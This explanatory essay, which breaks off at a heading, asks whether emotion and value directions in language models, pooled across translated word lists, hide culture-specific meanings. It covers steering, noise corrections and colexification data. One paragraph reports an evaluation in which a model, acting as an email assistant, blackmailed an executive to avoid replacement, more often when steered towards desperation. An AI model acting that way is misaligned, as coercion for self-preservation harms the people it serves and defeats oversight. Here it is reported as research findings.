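# Do value and emotion directions built from translated words carry culture-specific meanings?

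## How a direction is built from words in several languages

A concept direction is a line in a language model's internal space along which texts expressing a concept, such as pride or fairness, differ from texts expressing its opposite. Researchers use these directions to measure how strongly a passage expresses the concept and to change what a model writes. Many researchers work only in English. Others translate a list of opposed words into several languages and compute one direction from all the translations together. This calculation always produces a line, but the line's meaning is less clear, because "proud" and its dictionary equivalents in Hausa or Japanese may not mean quite the same thing to the people who use them.

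### From words to a line

A large language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers, around thirty or forty in a small model. At every layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand of them, called the activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, where texts with similar meanings tend to be near each other. Work on concept directions also makes a stronger assumption, the "linear representation hypothesis", that a concept corresponds to a straight-line displacement in this space, so that moving a point one way makes the text express more pride and moving it the other way makes it express more shame.

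The usual way to find that displacement is difference in means. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, apply it to bare words. They feed each positive word to the model and record its activation at a given layer. Where the model splits a word into several tokens, as one model splits "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence", they average over the pieces. Then they average over all the positive words, do the same for the negative words, and subtract:

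v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The direction v is μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the positive words and μ⁻ is the mean activation of the negative words. For example, suppose each activation had only two numbers, with "proud" at (4, 7), "honoured" at (6, 5), "ashamed" at (1, 6) and "disgraced" at (3, 8). The positive mean is (5, 6), the negative mean is (2, 7), and the direction is (3, −1). The second number is similar in both means, so subtracting removes most of it. Subtracting likewise cancels whatever the two lists have in common, such as being adjectives or being English.

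The choice of opposite matters as much as the choice of concept. Pairing "proud" with "ashamed" gives a different direction from pairing it with "humble". For this reason, *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) treats the pair as the basic unit, and it extracts directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites.

To read a text with a direction, one compares the text's activation a with v by cosine similarity:

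cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The answer is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. In the toy example, "proud" scores about 0.20 and "ashamed" about −0.16. Researchers also train probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that learn their own weights from labelled activations and don't have to use the difference in means. Either method can show that information about pride is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

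Steering tests that. One adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing:

a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. Scherbakov and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to write a short post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. Without steering, the post attributed such change to hard work and determination. When the model was pushed towards "helplessness" and away from "hardiness", the post described people as often stuck in the economic bracket they were born into. Too strong a push makes the text incoherent. Laurent and colleagues got gibberish when they altered every number in a layer, so they altered only the numbers that best separated positive from negative words.

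Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, traces this arithmetic to static word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers summarising which other words it appears with. Directions between antonyms in those embeddings already recovered people's ratings of size, danger and temperature, and of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated the body is).

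### Word lists, sentences and stories

The recipe needs text on both sides of the contrast, and the kind of text makes a difference to what comes out.

Single words take the least effort to collect. An early steering method used two, subtracting the activation of "Hate" from that of "Love". Laurent and colleagues used a dictionary of human valence ratings from 0 to 1, putting words above 0.8 in the positive list and words below 0.2 in the negative one. Such dictionaries exist for languages that have few labelled sentences. However, a word on its own has no context to show which sense is meant. "Proud" can describe a parent at a graduation or a man who won't ask for help, and the word alone gives a single activation for both senses.

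Contrasting sentences narrow down what a direction captures. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, collected pairs of messages on the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba, with 100 pairs per language over 25 topics. They also tested whether a different sample of topics would give the same direction, which most studies don't do. They split the topics in half, computed a direction from each half and took the cosine between them. Across four models, the cosine was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Probes could still tell pleased from annoyed Yoruba messages better than chance, so a working classifier doesn't guarantee a stable direction. A low cosine between an English direction and a Yoruba one could therefore come entirely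 from instability in the Yoruba one.

Stories supply the most context, and the best-known example comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used 171 English emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories on each of 100 topics, conveying the emotion through actions, sensations and dialogue without using the word or a direct synonym. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get each emotion's direction, they subtracted the average across all the emotions from that emotion's average, then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. For most analyses, they used a layer about two-thirds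 of the way through the model.

The resulting "emotion vectors" behaved much as their names suggest. The axis along which the 171 vectors varied most tracked human ratings of pleasantness (a correlation of 0.81 over 45 words), and another tracked arousal (0.66). Steering with the vectors also had large effects. In one test, the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. An early version of the model did so 22% of the time, and a small push along "desperate" raised that to 72%. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and acts on them, but they don't claim that it feels them.

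In their discussion, Sofroniew and colleagues write that models learn "culturally and linguistically grounded concepts of emotion" from their training text. They cite work by Wu and colleagues in which a model's emotion features predicted people's ratings of words across languages. In Sofroniew and colleagues' own results, the Chinese character 震 ("shake" or "shock") is among the five tokens that the "surprised" vector promotes most, so that vector is not confined to English vocabulary. But this is only one of the sixty tokens they list for twelve emotions, so it's hard to conclude much from it.

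Both the reference point and the stories used to build a direction lean towards English. The reference point for "proud" is the average of a list of English emotion words, rather than an antonym, and a list drawn up in another language would have a different average. Sofroniew and colleagues print five sample stories for "proud", all in English, and four of them are about the character's own success, such as a restaurant's second Michelin star or a valuable find to mention casually at Thanksgiving. When they sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "proud" was grouped with "smug", "greedy", "triumphant" and "vindictive". This may well be a fair picture of one kind of pride, but someone starting from another language's word might have picked other occasions for it.

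Replications give some reason to think that the choice of stories matters. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. Valence came out clearly whichever model had written the stories, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. For arousal, the correlation peaked at 0.45 and 0.41 in the two models with Gemma's stories, but never passed 0.21 with Apertus's stories. Since changing the writer affected the arousal results, changing the setting from American to Nigerian might also have an effect, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

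Using stories from an independent replication, Barenholtz replaced the language model's activations with averaged static word vectors and could still distinguish each of twelve emotions from the others, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The stories never name the emotion, but stories about the same emotion, such as grief, share vocabulary. The comparison doesn't cover the language models' steering effects. Still, part of what people call a concept direction may reflect which words appear together in English prose, and those patterns differ in other languages.

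### Adding languages

To build a direction from several languages, researchers first translate each word pair, so that proud/ashamed becomes *orgulloso/avergonzado* in Spanish. They can then compute a separate direction for each language and compare them, or pool the words from all the languages and compute a single direction. Laurent and colleagues pooled dictionaries in eleven languages, including English, Chinese, Basque, Hausa and Javanese, and compared the resulting direction with an English-only one for steering sentiment. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates a direction per language for categories such as metaphor and irony, averages them, and then examines what remains in each language after subtracting the average.

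Separate directions for each language may be more informative, but they need a lot of data. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports valence directions built from just nine emotion stories, with cosines of 0.47 between English and Spanish, 0.46 between Spanish and French, and 0.16 between English and French. The paper interprets these as evidence that the languages share much of a direction but not all of it. That may be right, but Scherbakov and colleagues found that two directions for the *same* concept, each built from a separate batch of eight stories per side, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was above 0.9. The comparison is loose because the models differ, and because translated stories share their plots while separate batches don't. Still, it suffices to show that a cosine of 0.47 is a poor basis for saying that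 Spanish speakers have a different idea of what is pleasant.

Scherbakov and colleagues generated about two million stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German and pooled them. When they left one language out and tested the direction on it, the direction ranked a story expressing the concept above a story expressing the opposite more than 99% of the time. However, a single sentence of guidance defined each pair of opposites for all five languages, and the same two models wrote all the stories. The Russian stories about honesty therefore illustrate that sentence in Russian. The test doesn't show whether a Russian writer given only the Russian word would have drawn the same contrast.

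Said and colleagues collected both native and translated messages in Hausa and Yoruba, which gives some evidence of how translation affects a direction. The direction from native writing had a median cosine of 0.34 with the direction from human translations of English messages, and 0.40 with the direction from machine translations. Both figures are low for directions meant to capture the same contrast in the same language. Some of the difference between the native and translated directions must be noise, because the human translations also gave the least stable directions, and the native authors had written different messages to begin with.

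### Language, sense and culture

When directions from two languages do differ, beyond what noise explains, there are at least three possible reasons, and researchers often run them together.

A model's activations for Hausa text are in a different region from those for English text, whatever the text is about. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) built directions from word pairs for language contrasts as well as for contrasts like male/female, and found a clear signal for most pairs of languages. Subtraction removes this difference as long as each language makes up the same share of the positive and negative lists. If a translator finds ten Hausa words for pride but only six for shame, the pooled direction will also contain some of the difference between Hausa and English.

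Word senses also differ between languages. A translator can render "pride" in Spanish as *orgullo* or as *soberbia*, which is pride as a fault. Often the translator has no such choice, because the language uses one word for two concepts, such as grief and regret. Linguists call this colexification. The translation of an English list would then contain the same word twice, and both concepts would enter the calculation as the same activation. Databases of these overlaps cover many languages and show where a translated list is likely to go wrong.

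People from different cultures can use the same word in the same sense and still disagree about what deserves pride, who may show it and in front of whom. Cultural boundaries also don't match language boundaries. People speak English in Lagos, Glasgow and Singapore, and a Hausa speaker in Kano may switch to English at work without changing culture. A direction for English is therefore an average over many cultures, weighted by who wrote the training text. A Yoruba direction based on three authors, as in the study by Said and colleagues, is a small sample of any culture.

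*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) cites work by Soriano and Ogarkova in which English "frustration" resembles anger, while its counterparts in Spanish, French and German are closer to sadness. The dictionaries may have paired words with different senses, or speakers of these languages may tend to feel different things when they are thwarted. These explanations are hard to separate in practice, and activations alone are not enough to tell which is right.

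### Three hypotheses

A pooled direction for pride or fairness could be any of three things.

A direction built from words in several languages could represent one shared concept. The languages would then have different names for something all speakers recognise, and averaging over them would remove what is peculiar to each. Psychology offers some support for this, at least for broad dimensions. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) reviews studies in which valence and arousal could be at least partly recovered in languages as different as Polish and English. If the concept is shared, directions from different languages should agree about as well as directions from two samples of one language, including when native speakers write the material from scratch.

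A direction pooled across languages could blend distinct concepts. The same paper cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's argument that word meanings belong to culture-specific systems of interpretation and so don't correspond exactly across languages. The pooled direction would then fall between several meanings and might match none of them. If so, the part of each language's direction that the pooled direction leaves out should be stable across samples and match what fieldworkers and native speakers report about the word.

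The direction could also represent an English concept, even when it is built from words in other languages. Training text is heavily English, and Laurent and colleagues describe how this tends to give models an "Anglocentric" internal structure, with well-resourced languages close to English and the rest more weakly attached. The word lists also favor English concepts, because translators look for the closest match to the English original. If so, directions built from translated words should be closer to the English direction than directions built from native writing are.

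The shared-concept and English-label hypotheses both predict high cosines between languages. Cosines are the easiest thing to measure, but they can't be used to distinguish the two hypotheses without evidence about what speakers mean. The answer may also differ from word to word, since "pleasant" could turn out to be shared while "honour" is a blend.

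## What averaging over translations keeps and what it loses

Cosines between languages can also be high when speakers mean partly different things, and the algebra of averaging explains why.

### What pooling does to each part

Suppose that a language's direction for proud/ashamed is the sum of three parts:

v_ℓ = s + c_ℓ + n_ℓ

All the languages share the part s. The part c_ℓ reflects what only speakers of language ℓ mean by these words. The noise n_ℓ is the part that would change if the researcher picked other words or sentences for the same concept in the same language.

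The overall difference between Hausa text and English text needs no term because subtraction removes it. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured the size of such differences by giving a translation model from Meta single words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages. The concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation in the activations, the language for 25.7%, and particular combinations of concept and language for the other 29.6%. Subtracting within a language removes the 25.7% due to language but leaves the 29.6%, which is a mixture of c and n. These can't be separated with only one word per concept in each language.

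Averaging the directions of L languages gives:

v̄ = s + (1/L) Σ c_ℓ + (1/L) Σ n_ℓ

Averaging directions from L languages keeps the part they share at full length. If the culture-specific parts are unrelated and each has length c, they are roughly perpendicular, and their average has length about c/√L. That is half of c with four languages and a quarter with sixteen. Independent noise shrinks in the same way.

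But if m of the L languages have the *same* culture-specific part, its length in the average is (m/L)c. Adding languages shrinks it only if they come from outside that group. Three quarters of it remains whether three of four languages share it or thirty of forty do.

Averaging cancels language-specific differences that point in opposite directions. If half the languages depart from the shared meaning s in one direction and half in the other, the average is a concept that none of the speakers has. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports shifts of this sort in models trained on English and a second language. The same English concept moved towards one end of a contrast or the other, depending on the second language.

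The part s also contains whatever else the lists have in common besides shared meaning, including the influence of the English list behind them. Laurent and colleagues used a dictionary of machine translations from English, in which each translation keeps the valence rating of the English word. If Javanese speakers would rate a word for politeness differently, the calculation does not include their rating. Pooling eleven such lists preserves the English ratings in full, as if eleven cultures had agreed on them. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge this and call the universality of their direction "mathematical rather than cultural".

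### A worked illustration

As a hypothetical example, let s have length 1, and let each of four languages have a culture-specific part of length 0.3, perpendicular to s. Languages A, B and C share the same part, a. Language D has a different part, d, perpendicular to a. There is no noise.

The cosine between a majority language and D is:

cos(A, D) = 1 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.917

The pooled direction is s + ¾a + ¼d, and its cosines with the individual languages are:

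cos(pooled, A) = (1 + 0.75 × 0.09) / (√1.05625 × √1.09) = 0.995

cos(pooled, D) = (1 + 0.25 × 0.09) / (√1.05625 × √1.09) = 0.953

The pooled direction contains three times as much of a as of d, but anyone who saw only these three cosines would probably conclude that the four languages share one concept. High cosines don't show that the meanings are the same, because a large shared part can hide a real difference in the rest. Laurent and colleagues' pooled direction had cosines of 0.937 to 0.997 with the single-language directions they compared, which would fit this illustration about as well as it fits a single concept.

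Even a very large difference can leave the majority's cosine with the pooled direction high. If the culture-specific parts were as long as the shared part, A's cosine would still be 0.97, while D's would fall to 0.69. The lowest cosine is therefore more informative than the average.

In practice nobody observes s, so researchers use the average in its place. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), which steers the language a model writes in, assumes that the average over languages is language-agnostic content and that the remainder is specific to each language. That seems reasonable for choosing an output language, but it causes a problem for studying culture. Subtracting the pooled direction in the illustration leaves ¼(a − d) for A and ¾(d − a) for D. D then looks three times as unusual as A, although their culture-specific parts started at the same length, because the average treats most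 of the majority's culture-specific part as shared meaning.

*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar assumption, averaging a model's internal features over an English text and its French or Chinese translation. This removed, for example, a feature that responded to the letter "N" in the English version, and the paper calls what is left a "purer" representation of meaning. That is surely right for the letter "N", but averaging would also weaken a feature for a meaning that only English speakers give a word, and experiments with averaged word meanings, discussed later, found that language-specific senses get lost.

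Pooling doesn't necessarily weight languages equally, either, because a language with a longer direction contributes more to a plain average. In Qwen3-4B, one of Laurent and colleagues' models, the Chinese direction reached a length of about 1,150 and the Javanese one stayed below 200. If D's direction were a fifth as long as the others, the pooled direction would weight a fifteen times as heavily as d, instead of three times. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* avoids this by rescaling every language's direction to length 1 before averaging.

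### Allowing for noise

Because noise lowers cosines even when meanings are identical, one has to compare a cosine between languages with repeat measurements *within* each language.

Suppose that the English and Spanish directions have a cosine of 0.45, and that a second English list of the same size gives a cosine of 0.60 with the first, as does a second Spanish list with the first Spanish one. If the noise is independent, it lengthens each direction without adding to the overlap between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the correction for correlations in 1904, and Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, restates it. For directions it becomes:

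corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(repeat₁ × repeat₂) = 0.45 / √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.75

This changes the interpretation a good deal. In terms of the illustration, a cosine of 0.45 would mean that the culture-specific part is about 1.1 times as long as the shared part, while a cosine of 0.75 would mean that it is a little over half as long.

The size of the word list also matters. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for difference-in-means directions. If one splits the examples in half and computes a direction from each half, the expected cosine is about:

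1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples on each side of the contrast, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the two means divided by the spread of the examples in a single dimension. Using four times as many examples would raise a repeat cosine from 0.60 to about 0.86, and the observed cosine between English and Spanish from 0.45 to about 0.64, even though the words' meanings would not change.

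A repeat cosine computed from two halves of a list is too low to compare with a cosine computed from full lists. If the 0.60 came from half-lists and the 0.45 from full lists, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts the 0.60 to 0.75, and the corrected cosine is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, not 0.75. Said and colleagues include this step. In the smallest of their Gemma models, half-sample cosines were 0.70 for native Hausa messages and 0.57 for machine-translated ones. If the native and translated directions differed only through noise, the cosine between them should have been about 0.77. It was 0.52, so the two probably do differ. For Yoruba in the same model, the observed cosine was 0.30 and the expected one 0.26, but the directions are too noisy to show whether translation changed anything.

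The correction can also produce impossible values. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two scores for how hard an image is to classify and got correlations above 1 in 70 of 100 image classes. Dividing by a repeat value close to zero inflates the result. They recommend correcting only when both repeat values are clearly above zero, which would exclude some of the Yoruba directions.

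A harder problem is that the errors in a list and its translation aren't independent. If an English list has too many words about winning, so will its Spanish translation, and this raises the cosine between the two. Said and colleagues saw this effect when they translated Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back. In all fifteen comparisons, the cosine with the original was higher than it should have been given the noise, because the two sets had the same quirks. A fairer test would compare one English list with the Spanish translation of a different English list.

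Building the same direction twice shows how high a cosine between translations could be, but interpreting that cosine also requires knowing how high it would be for a different concept. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) measured both in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, by building each emotion direction twice from recordings of separate groups of speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" and "surprise" had one of 0.60. If a study found a cosine of 0.60 between "angry" in English and in Spanish, it would be nearly as high as for the same emotion, but no higher than for a different one. This problem doesn't affect every emotion, since the two "sad" directions were far closer to each other than to any other emotion's. Cosines also depend most on the dimensions in which activations vary most, which can make vectors look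 more alike than their meanings are, according to *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026).

### Why a pooled direction can work better and still be wrong

Directions averaged across languages often perform well. *SteerEval* (2026), which uses steering to improve automatic scoring of summaries in several languages, found that one averaged vector nearly always did at least as well as vectors tuned for each language, and suggests that averaging suppresses language-specific noise. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, the average of the other languages' directions matched or beat a language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. Removing the component along that average from a language's own direction made it perform worse in all 24.

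This is weak evidence that the concept is shared, because pooling also reduces noise. Suppose each direction in the illustration had enough noise to give a repeat cosine of 0.60. D's own measured direction would have a cosine of 0.77 with D's true, noise-free direction. The pooled direction would have a cosine of 0.88, even though three quarters of its culture-specific content comes from concepts other than D's. Pooling is therefore useful when data are scarce, but its better performance is a poor reason to think it has found what speakers of D mean. The leftover part is at a disadvantage because it contains most of the noise and the experimenters scaled it up to full strength before using it. They also measured only whether a text contained a metaphor or an idiom, which may not depend on the finer points of usage in each language.

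### Opposites mostly differ in pleasantness

"Proud" and "ashamed" differ most in how pleasant they are. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words on scales such as warm/cold and ugly/beautiful, and found that three dimensions captured much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity. Later work found the same three in many countries. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) matches them to valence, dominance (how much in control one feels) and arousal.

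In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same structure in language models. They used ten pairs of antonyms to build a direction for each of 28 contrasts, such as kind/cruel and foolish/wise, and measured 301 words along these directions. Three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the contrasts had been unrelated. In all three sizes of Gemma 3, bad/good was the contrast most closely tied to the first dimension.

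A direction for pride may therefore be largely a direction for pleasantness, the part of the meaning most likely to be shared across languages. If two languages' directions for "proud" share a valence part of length 1, and the remaining parts each have length 0.5 and are unrelated, the cosine between the directions is still 1/1.25 = 0.80. Two words with nothing in common except being pleasant would look like fairly good translations of each other. Mathewson derives an expected cosine of about D/√(D² + σ²) between one language's direction and the pooled one, where D is the length of the shared difference between two words and σ is the typical length of each language's own deviation. Strongly opposed words have a large D, so they give high cosines almost regardless of finer differences.

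The same problem affects steering. When Kozlowski and colleagues pushed the word "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call it kind. Across pairs of contrasts, these side effects were larger when the cosine between the two directions was higher. A pooled pride direction could therefore seem to transfer well because it makes text sound happier in every language, even if it doesn't convey anyone's idea of pride.

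Researchers could remove the valence direction before comparing languages, or contrast words that are about equally pleasant, such as "proud" and "grateful". I expect either to reveal more than contrasting "proud" with "ashamed", but removal has drawbacks. When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the space to make directions less correlated, agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. In Moshi, Kuli found that removing half of what the emotion directions shared improved steering towards "angry", while removing all of it nearly eliminated the effect. Some of the overlap is part of what the words mean, so a pride direction with all pleasantness removed may no longer represent pride.

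### Words with two senses

A word read without context, like "proud", gets a single activation for all its senses. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) showed that in static embeddings, a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses. For "tie", these include the item of clothing, the drawn match and the act of fastening.

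Among Mathewson's 101 concepts, "bark", "lie" and "fly" ranked near the bottom for agreement across languages. Each has two unrelated meanings in English that most languages express with different words. Putting the words into a sentence ("I saw a … near the river") raised average agreement from 0.45 to 0.58. But the sentence was in English for every language, so some of the increase must come from the identical English text around each word.

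A word's unwanted second sense does less damage in a longer list. If that sense accounts for half of the word's activation, it makes up half of one side of a single word pair, but only a twentieth of a side with ten words. Pooling across languages dilutes it further if only one language has the double meaning. If related languages use one word for the same two concepts, they share the unwanted sense, and it remains after pooling.

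### What each hypothesis predicts

With these mechanisms, we can say more exactly what a shared concept, a blend and an English label would each look like. The table assumes that researchers have corrected for noise and checked that the result isn't only valence. "Nearest neighbours" are the words whose activations have the highest cosine similarity with the direction.

| | One shared concept | A blend of different concepts | An English concept in foreign words |
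|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines between languages | Close to 1, for translated and native material alike | Below 1, and higher within groups of related languages; the pooled direction is closest to the largest group | Close to 1 for translated lists, but lower between translated and native material |
| Nearest neighbours | Equivalent words in every language | Different words in different languages, stable across fresh samples; the pooled direction has mostly the majority's | Translations of the English neighbours, even where native writing links the word to others |
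| Transfer of steering | Any language's direction works about as well as any other, apart from noise | Pleasantness transfers but finer meaning doesn't; each language's leftover part has its own repeatable effect | The English direction works about as well as the pooled one, and the output expresses the English concept in every language |
| Agreement with native speakers | Equally good in every language | Better for a language's own direction than for the pooled one, with the worst fit in minority languages | Best for English speakers, and worse where local usage is further from English |

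## Colexification and word-use data on emotion terms

Interpreting a cosine between two languages' directions requires outside evidence about what speakers mean. Linguists can gather some of this evidence on a large scale by looking at which concepts share a word in each language, or which words people use in similar contexts. Both kinds of data suggest that translations of emotion words match less well than translations of colour or number words. But some of the mismatch comes from poor data, and it's uncertain how closely the rest corresponds to cultural differences.

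### Twenty-four emotion concepts in 2,474 languages

Persian has one word, *ænduh*, for both grief and regret. The Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa, a language of Dagestan, has one word, *dard*, for both grief and anxiety. A dictionary could translate both words as "grief", but Persian speakers may think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, applied this reasoning to 2,474 languages from 20 language families.

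They preferred word lists to experiments because word lists cover far more cultures and don't depend on how an experimenter phrases a question about emotion. Most cross-cultural studies of emotion compare only two groups, and studies that make participants choose from a fixed set of answers have tended to find more agreement between cultures than studies that let participants answer freely.

The lists came from CLICS, the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications. CLICS gives each concept an English label and records a colexification wherever a language has the same word form for two concepts. Jackson and colleagues used a version with 2,439 concepts, 24 of them emotion concepts. For each language family, they built a network of emotion concepts. They linked two concepts if some languages in the family had one word for both, and the link was stronger if more languages did. They then divided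 each network into "communities", groups of concepts with stronger links to one another than to concepts outside the group. Anxiety might be in a community with fear in one family and with grief in another.

To compare the communities of two families, they used the adjusted Rand index (ARI). This looks at every pair of concepts and asks whether both families put the pair in the same community:

ARI = (b − e) / (m − e)

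Here b is the number of pairs that share a community in both families, and e is the number expected by chance. To get m, we count the pairs that share a community in each family and average the two counts. An ARI of 1 means that the communities are identical, 0 means that they agree only as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less than that.

For example, suppose there are six concepts, which form 15 pairs. Family A groups grief with regret, anxiety with fear, and love with joy, which makes three grouped pairs. Family B groups grief, anxiety and fear together, groups love with joy, and leaves regret on its own, which makes four. Both families group anxiety with fear and love with joy, so b = 2. The number of shared pairs expected by chance is e = 3 × 4 / 15 = 0.8, and m = (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5. The ARI is therefore (2 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8) = 0.44.

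Across all 190 pairs of families, the mean ARI for emotions was 0.09, barely better than chance. In the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, anxiety was close to fear, while in Austroasiatic languages it was closer to grief and regret. Anger was related to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian languages. *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019), a press statement from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, adds that Austronesian languages associate surprise with fear, whereas Tai-Kadai languages associate it with hope and wanting.

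Missing data can lower the index, just as real differences can. In the six-concept example, suppose linguists had recorded only one colexification in Family B, between love and joy. Then b = 1, e = 0.2 and m = 2, and the ARI is again 0.44, although nothing in Family B's data conflicts with Family A's grouping. Jackson and colleagues recognised that concepts without links lower the index, so they repeated the comparison using only pairs of families whose communities were more alike than expected by chance. Only 57 of the 190 pairs met this condition, and their mean ARI was 0.22. If anything, this figure should overstate the agreement, because they chose the pairs for their similarity.

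They also ran the analysis on colour words. The mean ARI was higher for colours than for emotions, at 0.35 over all pairs of families and 0.41 in the stricter comparison. The gap remained when they used equal numbers of colour and emotion concepts. This suggests that the low figures for emotions don't come from the way CLICS labels concepts, which should have lowered the figures for colours too.

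Language families spoken closer together had more similar emotion communities. The correlation between distance and ARI was −0.26 over all pairs and −0.29 in the stricter set. Distance accounts for only about 7 or 8% of the variation, but even a weak link is a problem for pooling, because averaging shrinks the culture-specific part of a direction only when languages differ independently, and neighbouring languages evidently don't.

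### Pleasantness and arousal

Jackson and colleagues also looked for what all the families had in common. They had 200 people online rate the emotion concepts on six dimensions: valence, activation (also called arousal), dominance, certainty, sociality, and whether the emotion involves approaching or avoiding something. They added five neutral words, such as "ordinary" and "nondescript". Then they built a statistical model that used the ratings to predict which community each concept belonged to, and removed one dimension at a time to see how much worse the model fitted.

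The Akaike information criterion measures that loss of fit, with a penalty for models that use more variables. Removing valence raised it by 324 points on average, and removing activation raised it by 209. Removing any other dimension raised it by no more than 36. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 families for which the model could be fitted, and activation in the other six.

This is fairly good evidence that valence and arousal organise emotion words in many languages, because a single set of ratings helped to predict which concepts share words even in language families unrelated to English. But if speakers of an Austronesian language find surprise unpleasant and speakers of a Tai-Kadai language find it pleasant, one set of ratings can't reflect both. According to Concepticon's entry *Concept list Jackson 2019 24*, the ratings also cover only 20 of the 24 concepts, because the researchers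 collected them before extending the data.

The neutral words may also have favoured valence and activation. The model tested how well each dimension separated the emotion communities from words like "nondescript". Nearly any emotion is more pleasant or unpleasant, and more arousing, than something nondescript, but it isn't necessarily more certain or more social. The remaining dimensions might have performed better in a test that only separated groups of emotions from each other.

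Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom fell into the same community, but there were exceptions, such as in some Austronesian languages that use the same word for pity and love. If a translated list had "love" on the positive side and "pity" on the negative side, that word would appear on both sides and cancel out when the researcher subtracts the means. The direction would lose one of its positive words in those languages, and the researcher might not notice.

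### Gaps in the lists and English labels

The word lists have large gaps. Lindquist, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The cultural evolution of emotion*, cite the 2019 study's finding that only 22% of languages have a word roughly equivalent to "fear" and only 13% have one for "surprise". They think both figures are probably too low, because dictionaries of small languages are incomplete. Out of 2,474 languages, those shares would be about 540 for fear and 320 for surprise. A colexification of two emotions can only appear in languages whose lists cover both, so any one link may be based on far fewer than 2,474 languages.

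The comparison with colours only partly answers this. It rules out faults that affect every concept equally, but some faults probably affect emotion words more than colour words. A fieldworker can hold up a colour chart but has to explain "regret", often in a language that neither person grew up speaking. Majid (2019) warns in *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, a commentary published with the study, that eliciting emotion words through a lingua franca leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding. Some of the gap between 0.09 and 0.35 could therefore come from differences in the quality of the lists.

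Random errors alone wouldn't produce a link with geographic distance, and Jackson and colleagues point to that link as evidence that the variation is cultural. But Majid suggests that linguists who work in the same region may use the same lingua franca and conventions for describing words, which could make neighbouring languages look more alike than they are. This would not explain why the language families differ so much overall.

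Majid's more basic objection is to the English labels. CLICS treats grief and regret as separate concepts that share the Persian word *ænduh*, but Persian speakers might have a single concept that covers both. Many linguists say that a language with one word for green and blue has one colour category, "grue", rather than two categories with the same name. If *ænduh* likewise names one concept, then counting links between English-labelled concepts understates how much languages differ, because it misses differences in the concepts themselves.

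If *ænduh* has two senses, a researcher building directions could use sentences about funerals and missed opportunities to obtain separate activations for grief and regret. If it has only one sense, changing the context would change the situation described without isolating a Persian concept that matches English "grief". Researchers can use colexification data to find words like *ænduh*, but not to determine whether each has one sense or two.

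### Why languages use one word for two concepts

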